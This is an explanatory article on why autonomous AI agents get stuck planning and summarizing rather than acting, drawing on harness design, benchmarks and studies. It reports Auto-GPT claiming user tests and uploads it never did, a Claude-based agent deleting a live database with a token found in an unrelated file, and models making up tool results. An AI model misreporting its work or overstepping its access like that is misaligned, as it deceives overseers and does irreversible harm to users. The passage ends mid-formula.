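# Planning and summarizing loops in autonomous AI agents

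## How an agent turns text into action

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, with tools that let the text it writes change files, run tests or send emails. Someone gives the agent a task and leaves it to work, sometimes for minutes and sometimes for days. The agent writes a lot besides the requested result, such as plans, analyses, notes and status reports. A long task usually needs some of this, but in some runs the agent keeps planning, revising the plan and summarizing its status without making progress on the task. People who run agents can easily miss this, because a run full of well-written plans looks a lot like one in which work is getting done.

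### The loop

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can't open a file. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the history and decides when a run is over. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, treats the harness as a separate object of study. It reports that the harness is often the limiting factor, since the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. So when an agent goes round in circles, the cause may be in the model or the harness.

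Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a small example. A user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`, the file that introduces a software project. The run then goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and the user's request.
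2. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. The response may include a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. In the example the model names the `shell` tool and supplies the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history and sends the whole history, now longer, back to the model.
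5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call, which ends the turn. Here that message is "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

Codex sends the model the entire history at every step, and the model has no other record of the run. A plan the model wrote ten steps ago is therefore text in its input, along with the results of any tool calls that followed. If no tool calls followed, the input contains the plan without any results, and nothing in the loop forces the next response to differ from the last.

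### Text that acts and text that doesn't

The model outputs plans, notes and edits as text, and they differ in what the harness does with them. The harness rewrites a file when the text is a request to edit it, but only stores a paragraph of analysis.

Tool calls don't mark the boundary between text and action, because an agent can call a tool without advancing its task. Codex, for example, has a built-in tool named `update_plan`, whose one required input is a plan. The harness executes a call to it like any other and adds an entry to the log (its record of tool calls and results), but the user's project doesn't change. An agent can also save its notes to a file, which changes the disk but doesn't advance the task.

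Classifying steps by what they do for the task works better, and four kinds are enough for most purposes. The README request can illustrate all four.

| Kind of step | Example | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the task's state | Writing the diagram into `README.md` | The file the user asked about |
| Gathering information | Printing `README.md` to see what it contains | What the model can take into account |
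| Planning | Calling `update_plan` with a list of things to do | The plan |
| Reporting | Telling the user "I added a diagram" | What the user believes |

Whether a step changes the task's state depends on the task as well as on the step. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state plus a criterion that someone can check, and one of their examples is "resolve this GitHub issue". If the desired end state is a written migration plan, then writing the plan changes the task's state, and an agent that does nothing else may be doing its job well.

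Progress is a change in the task's state, or in verified knowledge of it, that brings the requested result closer. Knowledge matters especially in debugging, where an agent that runs a test and learns which of two modules contains the bug has made progress without changing any code. The knowledge must be verified because an agent can write three paragraphs about which module is probably at fault without running anything or learning anything new.

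A planning loop is repeated planning or analysis that neither leads to action nor changes what the agent does next. A summarizing loop is repeated notes, reports or status updates that no later step uses and the task does not require. An agent that rewrites its plan three times because it found another dependency in each file it opened is not in a loop, since each new plan changes what it does next. A single unnecessary progress report wastes a little effort, but only a series of them is a loop.

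The closing message in Bolin's example is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did. The presence of a diagram in `README.md` is a checkpoint, a condition of the task that anyone can test without asking the agent. The two usually agree, but they are different kinds of evidence, and an agent stuck in a summarizing loop produces many self-reports.

### What the model can read, and what its user can

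The history can't grow forever because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The limit is counted in tokens (short pieces of words) and covers both what the model reads and what it writes in reply. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older history with something shorter so the run can continue. In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to start this. The model then wrote a summary of the conversation and continued from there. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. The replacement includes an encrypted item that the user can't read, which preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for Codex users, describes compaction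 as summarizing relevant information and discarding less relevant details.

Some summarizing is part of how an agent works. A compaction summary is very different from a summarizing loop because every later step depends on it. Chen and colleagues mention in passing that a harness that summarizes aggressively can fit a long task into a short context, but may lose something the agent needed.

Encryption also covers much of the model's thinking. Current models generally write out some reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and many companies hide the full text from users. In Bolin's example, the reasoning arrives as a short readable summary and an encrypted block. The harness sends the block back with the next request, and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. This makes a stuck agent harder to diagnose. The visible plans may be a small part of the planning, so an agent that seems to pause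 for a long time and then produces another outline could have been reasoning productively or repeating itself. The log records what it did next, which is often more useful to know.

Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model tends to write before it acts. Higher effort often helps on hard problems but takes more time and money. High effort differs from a planning loop, though the two can look alike from outside. An agent that reasons for ten minutes and then makes a correct edit is slow, but it isn't in a loop, because its reasoning led to action.

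### How training shapes what the model writes

Models learn to write all this in roughly three ways, which developers combine in various orders. The first is imitation. The model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then to reproduce examples of good answers and, for agents, of good runs with tool calls in them. The second uses human preference ratings. People compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the sort they preferred. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the tests pass. Step rewards go to intermediate steps and often come from a process reward model, a second model trained to score the first one's work as it proceeds. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics,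 where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single pass or fail after 300 steps gives little indication of which steps deserved the credit, and Chen and colleagues find that researchers have responded by creating denser, step-by-step signals. Ratings and step scores can both reward text that reads well whether or not it moved the task forward. They are therefore plausible causes when an agent writes instead of acting, but this description of training can't establish that they are responsible.

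### From the first public agents to late 2026

The failure dates back to the first public agents. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, put Auto-GPT online on March 30, 2023, and at about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released BabyAGI. Each was a fairly short program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe BabyAGI's loop as creating tasks, executing them and prioritizing the remaining ones, with a database to hold the results. But Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima's original version didn't carry out its responses. It wrote a task list, wrote text in answer to the first task, and revised the list. Other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

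*Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, an early hands-on review from Tom's Hardware, describes asking BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. BabyAGI listed five topics and wrote the first article. Then, instead of writing the second, it replaced the whole list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until the reviewer stopped it by hand. BabyAGI did write articles, but its constant re-planning kept it from ever working through a list.

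Auto-GPT's trouble was more that it reported work it hadn't done. At every step it printed its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and some self-criticism. Asked for a Windows tutorial, it wrote a draft and said it would test it on a sample group of users. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, although there were no users and the text had barely changed. On another task it reported that it had uploaded files to a web server, when it had no login details for any server and, as far as the reviewer knew, no way to upload files. It did produce the three web pages the reviewer had asked for, after 45 minutes and dozens of steps, but the privacy policy said the company might collect personal data even though he had specified that it did not.

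One reviewer's sessions show both halves of the problem in agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though they can't establish how common any of this was. At that stage, it was reasonable to wonder whether an agent could get past the first item on its own list.

Agents of late 2026 can plainly complete software tasks that take a person a day. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than the human. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude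 Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added much longer ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on the new set recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The week is approximate, because METR had to estimate most of the human times in the new set.

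Those are tidy tasks with answers a program can check. Results on ordinary work are lower, though also rising fast. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of the share of delegated research tasks that its agents completed without help. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of that rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that when Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. METR asked models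 to design new evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful.

These success rates don't distinguish planning loops, in which the agent writes plans and reports and gets nowhere, from other failures. An agent can also fall short of an employee's standard by misunderstanding the request, making an ordinary error or showing poor judgment. Agents can act, and often finish a day's software work unaided. People running them now need to know which models, kinds of task, instructions and harnesses still lead to planning loops.

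## Deciding whether an agent is stuck or preparing

Suppose an agent is asked to move a web shop to a new version of its payment library. After forty minutes, it has read thirty files and written three plans but edited nothing. It may be about to make a clean set of edits or to write a fourth plan. To tell which is more likely, a reviewer has to work out what effect the plans had, because neither the time taken nor the quality of the plans settles the question.

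### Four questions to ask

A good place to start is the last point in the log where the task's state changed or the agent verified something new. For each plan, note or report that the agent has written since then, ask:

1. Did the user ask for this text? If so, it counts as work on the task.
2. Did a later step use it? An agent uses a plan when it edits the files the plan lists, and a note when it relies on a fact in the note instead of looking the fact up again.
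3. Did it change what the agent did next? If the agent was reading the payment code before the plan and carries on reading the same code afterwards, probably not.
4. Could the agent have acted instead? An agent that lacks permission to edit files may have nothing better to do.

A plan or summary is wasted if the user didn't ask for it, no later step used it, it didn't change the next action, and the agent could have acted instead. Several of these in a row are a loop. If the agent couldn't have acted, it is blocked, and it needs a permission or an answer rather than a prompt to continue.

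While a run is still going, nobody can know whether a later step will use the plan, so it helps to set a point by which the agent should have started on it. For example, if the plan's first item is to replace the checkout call, the agent should attempt that within a few steps. If it writes another plan instead, what it learned between the two plans can help show whether it is stuck or preparing. Repeating the same plan under new headings suggests that it is stuck.

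Checking what an agent did after planning is more informative than reading its plan closely. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) declare a plan and then work one step at a time. They counted a run as keeping its plan if the agent carried out the checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, 22–45% of runs kept their plan, and for one pairing of model and benchmark the share was only 12%. Plan quality was also only weakly related to success. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a judge model gave DeepSeek's plans 2.84 out of 3, but the agent succeeded only 48% of the time with this procedure. Across all the procedures tested there, the correlation between a plan's score and success on the task was at most 0.18.

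Departing from a plan isn't a fault in itself, and it's hard to tell whether an agent has done so. Two people who checked a sample of the runs agreed only modestly on which ones had kept to the plan (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is more useful to ask whether the plan made any difference than whether the agent followed it exactly.

### Deleting the plan

One way to tell whether an agent is stuck or preparing is to imagine deleting a plan from the history and consider whether the rest of the run would have gone differently. In the payment example, if the agent hadn't written the first plan, it might have forgotten the code that handles refunds. Deleting the third plan would change nothing if it only restates the second, because the model can still read the second.

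Most people will run this test in their heads, but a harness that can save and restore a run can carry it out. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of it to train a controller that decides how long an agent should reason before each action. It restored the same history, files, memory and remaining budget into two copies of a run. One copy got a short reasoning allowance for the next step and the other a long one, and both then continued to the end under the same rules. The differences in final quality and total processing give an estimate of the value of the extra reasoning, including any later repairs it prevented. The same method would work for a plan if one copy kept it and the other had it removed.

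Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran a similar test within single replies. They took a small reasoning model's solutions to ten hard mathematics problems, cut each solution off before a given sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then compared the final answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that did the calculations. So a plan can strongly affect the answer even though it does none of the calculation. However, the model was solving mathematics problems without tools, and a planning sentence there uses far fewer tokens than a page of planning in an agent's run.

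*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind on agents, covering 21,120 runs on software bugs. The harness instructed the agents to follow a plan in which they found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, fixed it and checked the fix. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, but its success rate still fell a lot without it, so a plan can influence a run even when few of the later steps visibly match it. It is therefore worth trying the deletion test as well as looking for signs of use. Dropping one phase often did more harm than removing the whole plan. Adding a final phase in which the agent summarized its changes made little difference for three of the models, roughly as one would expect of text that no later step uses.

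A single rerun is weak evidence, because agents behave differently each time. Without the plan, each model in that study fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. After repeated runs, only 4 to 16 of these fixes still seemed to result from removing the plan.

### When another plan is worth writing

Even a plan that changes the run may not be worth its cost. It pays when

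*g* × *V* > *C*,

where *g* is the expected gain in the chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost of planning. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, traces this way of thinking to Russell and Wefald, who argued in 1991 that a computation has to justify its cost by improving later decisions.

Suppose the payment migration is worth 200 dollars to the shop, and each version of the plan costs 3 dollars in tokens and delay. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical of an agent that rewrites a plan without learning anything between versions.

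| Version | Chance of success afterwards | Gain in points | Value of the gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 50% | | | | |
| First plan | 65% | 15 | 30 dollars | 3 dollars | +27 |
| First rewrite | 67% | 2 | 4 dollars | 3 dollars | +1 |
| Second rewrite | 67.5% | 0.5 | 1 dollar | 3 dollars | −2 |
| Third rewrite | 67.5% | 0 | 0 dollars | 3 dollars | −3 |

The agent should have started editing after the first rewrite. The rule has to apply to the next rewrite rather than to the total, because all four versions together still come out 23 dollars ahead, which hides the waste. Higher stakes justify more planning. If the migration were worth 2,000 dollars, the second rewrite would be worth 10 dollars and would cover its cost, but the third would still be a waste.

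New information can make planning worthwhile again. Suppose the agent runs a test and finds that the new library no longer has a function its plan depends on. The plan's chance of success falls to, say, 30%. A rewrite that brings it back to 65% is now worth 70 dollars.

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of the rule. The gain from replanning is the expected future reward under a new plan minus the expected reward under the current one. The cost is the sum of tokens, delay and instability, which is the harm done when an agent keeps changing direction. The paper models instability as proportional to *f* × (1 − *Q*), where *f* is how often the agent replans and *Q* is the average quality of its plans, so frequent replanning does the most damage when the plans are bad. The table above leaves instability out, so it probably overstates the net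 gain from the later rewrites.

Delay matters most when there is a deadline. In the simulated laboratory tasks of *Late but Valuable* (2026), an agent that misses the deadline incurs a penalty for a fallback action, so reasoning that reaches the right answer too late can be worth less than a quick guess. Tokens matter most when later steps need them, so Yan and colleagues' controller penalizes long reasoning more when the remaining budget is tight. On 126 programming problems, an agent running on Gemma 4 31B solved 86 with short reasoning at every step and 92 with long reasoning. When the controller chose between them, the agent solved 93 and used about half as many tokens as with long reasoning at every step. So most of the extra reasoning in the always-long runs was unnecessary, but some was needed.

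### How often agents should plan

Nobody running an agent knows *g* exactly, but experiments can show how performance changes with the amount of planning. Paglieri and colleagues varied how often Llama 3.3 70B planned while playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. When it never planned, it scored 0.343 and wrote about 560 tokens per game. When it planned every four steps, it scored 0.379 and wrote about 11,500. When it planned before every action, it scored 0.349 and wrote nearly 39,000. The differences in score are small, but the same pattern appeared in a second game, where the agent had to navigate a network it could only partly see. In that game, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which is consistent with it repeatedly changing its plan.

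How often an agent should plan depends on the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network game when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the game was easy for it. Telling the models to plan only when necessary didn't work well, as they tended to plan always or never. Training worked better, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, after seeing examples and then practising with rewards, scored 0.387 in Crafter and wrote only about 1,700 tokens per game. A judge model classified 20% of this agent's plans as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as replaced for a good reason, such as a monster turning up, so an abandoned plan is weak evidence of a planning loop.

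Some researchers think agents' main trouble is that they plan too little. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to picking whatever looks best right now. They tested this on questions that an agent answers by following links through a database of facts, and they included trap links that look good at first but lead somewhere worse. The step-by-step agent chose the trap at its first move 56% of the time, and after a first mistake it recovered in only 5% of cases. Their method simulates several moves ahead, scores where each path ends up, commits to one move and then repeats. With it, the agent chose the trap 18% of the time and recovered in 30% of cases. Forcing a correct first move made the basic strategies perform equally well, so most of the harm came from the early choice.

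This is evidence for comparing consequences before acting, not for writing longer plans, since a long plan may never compare two options. The models were also old (Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o), and the main tests gave them unusually complete information about what each move would do. On the household chores in ALFWorld, the lookahead method raised success from 61% to 78%. Training can apparently provide much of the same foresight, since an agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77% without the method.

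Newer models still seem to benefit from some explicit planning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave three frontier models a separate step for deciding what work was worth doing, and they improved in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks. The agents with this step also used more of their budget, so some of the improvement may come from doing more work. Still, a pause for planning doesn't always mean that an agent is stuck, and a rule that only punishes planning would encourage agents to skip useful steps. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the two DeepSeek models without a plan often went straight from reading the code to editing it, without reproducing the bug or checking the fix.

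### Hard cases

When the task is a research report, nearly everything the agent writes looks like part of the deliverable, so it helps to judge progress strictly by what the user asked for. A paragraph that answers one of the user's questions from a source the agent has read is progress, but a third outline usually isn't, unless the agent found something that didn't fit in the second. BabyAGI's ever-changing list of article topics was an early example of unproductive replanning.

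Long stretches of debugging can also look idle, because the agent only reads. In a company's blog post about its own agent, Andrea Luzzardi describes the agent investigating a flaky test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The agent wrote about a dozen database queries, moving from job records to hundreds of millions of raw log lines, and traced the problem to a software update three weeks earlier. It changed nothing along the way. In a case like this, one sign of progress is that each query rules something out or points to the next one. If the agent reads the same file four times and its list of possible causes stays the same, it's probably stuck.

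Notes written for use after compaction are hard to judge because their value comes later. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten facts to remember, deleted the file they came from and forced 108 compactions. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were absent from 106 of the 108 summaries. When the harness kept the same facts in a separate store and put them back after each compaction, the agent received them every time. But twelve ordinary coding runs with Claude Sonnet 5 all succeeded despite at least one compaction each, most of them without any stored notes. So a note is worth more when many compactions lie ahead and the fact would be hard to find again.

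A note also has to reach the model. In one of Saha's runs, the store held four notes relevant to the task, and the agent never opened it in 114 turns. These are one person's experiments with very few runs per condition, but they show how a good note can be useless because of the harness.

Papers on agents with memory offer some practical tests for notes. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reserves notes for information the agent expects to use again, such as a spreadsheet figure it will need in a document, and lets new notes replace outdated ones. The instructions in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) tell the agent to imagine its future self reading the file and ask whether each entry would be clear and actionable. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about long books, uses cruder limits. An agent must write at least one note before each context reset but fewer than five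 in total, and no two notes may share more than 80% of their vocabulary. Those numbers suit that task, but near-identical notes are a warning sign in any task.

Waiting for a slow process is fine if the rest of the task depends on the result. An agent that starts a two-hour test run and checks on it every ten minutes is just waiting, but it is in a loop if it writes a new status report at every check when nothing has changed. The harness may be part of the cause, since an agent that can't pause has to either stop or keep calling tools. A reviewer can also check whether the agent could have worked on a part of the task that didn't depend on the tests.

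Asking before an irreversible step can look like stalling too, but it is often the best choice. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) treats the choice between answering, asking for clarification, requesting support and declining as a small case of the cost-benefit rule. Under that rule, asking is worthwhile if the reply could change the outcome. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that hit an obstacle and, instead of asking anyone, used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a live database's storage volume, where the hosting service also kept the volume's backups. Asking would have taken a few minutes. The same reasoning doesn't justify asking again after the agent has the answer, or requesting approval for edits anyone could undo in seconds.

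### Similar failures with different causes

An agent can also get stuck repeating an action. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a trial at the software company Funnel that randomly assigned tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. In two runs, GLM repeated a single successful database query, 113 times in one and 254 in the other, without getting any new information. In one of these runs, the tool displayed only the first 20 rows, and the model kept running the query to get the rest. On average, GLM responded more than twice as fast as Opus, but it made 19 tool calls per task compared with 11 for Opus and took 14% longer to finish.

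Catovic puts much of the blame on the harness, which didn't make clear that the rows were a preview and had nothing to stop repeated calls. Some of the saved instructions referred to tables that didn't exist. Opus handled most of these problems. A loop detector that compares tool calls could catch the 254 identical queries, but it could easily miss an agent that rewords its plan every time.

A broken tool call can look like a planning loop even though the model is trying to act. In 349 runs of one condition tested by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the format the harness expected. The harness couldn't execute them, and the runs ended after repeated errors. Someone skimming the output would see a model that describes actions but never takes them. The raw log shows the format errors, so it's worth checking before changing the instructions.

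Long reasoning within one reply is a separate problem from a planning loop. *MetaCtrl* (2026) defines overthinking as continuing to reason after it has stopped being worthwhile, and underthinking as stopping while it still is. An agent can overthink every reply without being in a planning loop, or reason briefly in each reply and still spend the whole run rewriting its plan. Cuadron and colleagues count endless planning as one of three patterns of overthinking in agents, along with acting without waiting for results and quitting based on the model's own predictions.

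An agent that gives up early leaves a short log and unfinished work, while a looping agent leaves a long log. False claims of completion are easy to confuse with summarizing loops because both produce confident reports. The reports in a summarizing loop may be entirely accurate ("I have reviewed the payment code and am ready to begin"), but the agent keeps writing them. A single false claim is enough to do harm. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) includes a prompt that guards against such claims by instructing the model not to "present planned actions or generated arguments as executed work". In the payment example, a false claim can be caught by running a test purchase instead of relying on the report.

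## How often controlled tests find the problem

Nobody seems to have measured how often agents fall into planning loops. Researchers have counted overlapping problems, such as reasoning instead of acting, repeating earlier steps, and reasoning correctly but then taking the wrong action. Their results set rough upper limits on how often loops occur in a couple of models, and suggest that long reasoning is a poor indicator that an agent is stuck. Tests of newer models mostly find agents that act too early.

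### Overthinking in coding agents

Cuadron, Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test in *The Danger of Overthinking* (February 2025). They gave agents real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from open-source software, to see whether the agents tested their ideas on the software or just kept reasoning. All the agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The models ranged from 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. About half were reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

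The paper defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from outside. It describes three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and gets little done. In one example, an error message points to bad indentation on line 10. The agent wonders about rewriting the whole class and fixing other things, and line 10 stays wrong.
- In rogue actions, the agent reacts to a setback by sending several actions at once, each of which assumes that the one before it worked.
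- In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task because it predicts that its fix works, or that no fix will, without checking.

Only analysis paralysis resembles a planning loop.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, read the log of each run and scored it from 0 to 10. A score of 0–3 means the agent kept interacting with the software, and 8–10 means it relied entirely on its own reasoning. The judge was not told whether the agent had fixed the bug. As a check, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

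Reasoning models had an average score of 3.5, and the others 2.2. Models with higher scores also fixed fewer bugs. In a regression, each extra point was associated with a drop in the share of bugs fixed of 7.9 percentage points for reasoning models and 15.9 for the others.

Cuadron and colleagues then ran o1 two or three times on each bug at low reasoning effort and kept the run with the lowest score.

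| How o1 ran | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, low effort | 21.0% | 400 dollars |
| Once, high effort | 29.1% | 1,400 dollars |
| Twice, low effort, keeping the lower score | 27.3% | 800 dollars |
| Three times, low effort, keeping the lowest score | 30.3% | 1,200 dollars |

The abstract describes this as a performance gain of almost 30% with a 43% cut in cost, but those two numbers have different baselines. Two low-effort runs fix 30% more bugs than one, at twice the cost. Compared with one high-effort run, they cost 43% less but fix slightly fewer bugs. The $800 is twice the price of a single low-effort run, so it appears to leave out the cost of having Claude read every log. Three low-effort runs look like a slightly better deal than one high-effort run, though the difference in bugs fixed is small.

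Switching to native function calling made a much bigger difference. With native calling, the model issues tool calls through a structured interface instead of writing them into its text for the harness to find. The change raised o1's success at high effort from 29.1% to 47.7% and cut its average overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, native calling raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole jump.

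### How much the overthinking score can show

The paper gives one combined score and doesn't report how many runs showed each pattern, but the averages limit how common severe overthinking could have been. At most 13% of o1's runs with native function calling could have scored 8 or higher, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 1.05 even if every other run had scored zero. Without native calling, the limit is 30%. Some of the severe runs were presumably cases of rogue actions or early quitting, so severe analysis paralysis was probably rarer still. These estimates assume that the judge scored the runs correctly. The judge had less evidence for o1, because the logs didn't include that model's hidden reasoning.

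The study doesn't measure summarizing loops, because the judge's instructions count a summary of past work as good "even if done multiple times". They also give a score of 0 to an agent that applies the same failed fix three times in a row, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good." This fits the paper's definition, since the agent waits for feedback each time. But a low score doesn't rule out either failure, and a person running agents would want to know about both.

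The link between the score and failure is a correlation, and part of it comes from how the judge assigns scores. The judge gives a 10 to an agent that ends the task without applying its fix, and that agent can't have fixed the bug. Model ability probably explains another part. In both families that the paper compares by size, smaller models scored higher, and small models also fix fewer bugs for many other reasons.

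The gap between reasoning models and other models is similarly hard to interpret. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, averaged 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, averaged 2.31. If reasoning training by itself caused overthinking, the reasoning model in each pair should have overthought more than the other.

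Choosing between runs of o1 on the same bug gives better evidence, because neither the model nor the bug changes. Picking the run with the lower score raised success from 21.0% to 27.3%, so the score detects something associated with failure other than a weak model or a hard bug. That might be planning without action or, equally, quitting early.

Several numbers in the text also don't match the tables. The text describes reasoning models' scores as "nearly three times higher" than other models', but the scores are 3.5 and 2.2, a ratio of about 1.6. It reports o1's overthinking score as 35% higher at low effort than at high effort, but the table gives 2.77 and 2.43, a difference of 14%. The number of runs is 4,018 in the abstract but 3,908 in the results, and the number of models is 19 in the text but 17 in the appendix. None of these errors reverses a finding, but the larger figures shouldn't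 be quoted.

Overthinking was slightly higher (14%) at the setting that made o1 reason less. Long reasoning therefore can't be the whole problem, and turning the effort down may not help an agent that plans instead of acting.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, also found that longer reasoning did not necessarily mean more overthinking. They measured an overthinking rate for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks involving tool use, planning and problem solving. Claude wrote longer reasoning on seven of the nine, but DeepSeek-R1 overthought more. Its rate was highest in a simulated web shop, where the agent has to find a product that fits a customer's instructions. The paper shows the rates only in a chart, so they are more useful for comparing the two models than for estimating how common the problem is.

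The same study removed the explicit thinking step from agents to test whether they needed it. In the web shop, success rose from 71% to 87% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 76% to 89% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On ALFWorld's household chores, removing the step lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success from 95% to 84% but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 89% to 95%. So some written thinking is unnecessary in one task and necessary in another. DeepSeek-R1 overthought most in the web shop, yet it was the only one of the four models tested there that did worse without the thinking step, falling from 78% to 71%. With 55 tasks per test, that fall is only four tasks, but it doesn't suggest that written thinking held the model back.

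Zhou and colleagues report that reasoning models often wrote out a series of future actions and their expected results instead of acting and reading the real results. This looks more harmful than long deliberation. On a test of writing correct tool calls, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 16%, compared with 86% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to a tendency to make up data when real results weren't available. Auto-GPT's invented test users were an early example of this. Such an agent can appear to complete its whole plan, so a reviewer should check that each result in the text also appears in the log.

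### Repeated steps

Other researchers count repetition directly. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) studied distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the runs of a larger one. The teacher was GPT-4.1, and the students were eight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were to solve mathematics problems by writing code and to answer factual questions by searching the web. The students learned to use the tools but often got stuck on harder questions. A typical stuck agent sent almost the same search several times, even though the earlier searches had failed.

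The paper measures this in three ways. Each gives a turn a score from 0 to 1, based on the agent's written thought and its action together:

1. A lexical score compares the wording of the turn with every earlier turn and takes the closest match.
2. A semantic score does the same with numerical representations of meaning, so it can catch a repeated step in new words.
3. A judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the run and rates each turn. A completely new direction gets 0, and a copy of a failed action gets 1.

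The three measures agreed closely, with correlations above 0.92. In the worst cases the lexical score reached nearly 0.9, so the agent was nearly copying itself. Some repetition is harmless, so Cao and colleagues focus on the gap between the student's average score and the teacher's. The students repeated themselves substantially more than GPT-4.1, and the gap grew for smaller models and in longer runs. Part of the growth in longer runs may be an artefact, because later turns have more earlier turns to match.

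They then used the gap as a penalty in training. The student attempts a problem that the teacher has already solved, and training makes the teacher's run more likely and the student's own run less likely. The strength of the push depends on a margin:

*margin* = *c* × (½ × max(0, *gap*) + ½ × *W*),

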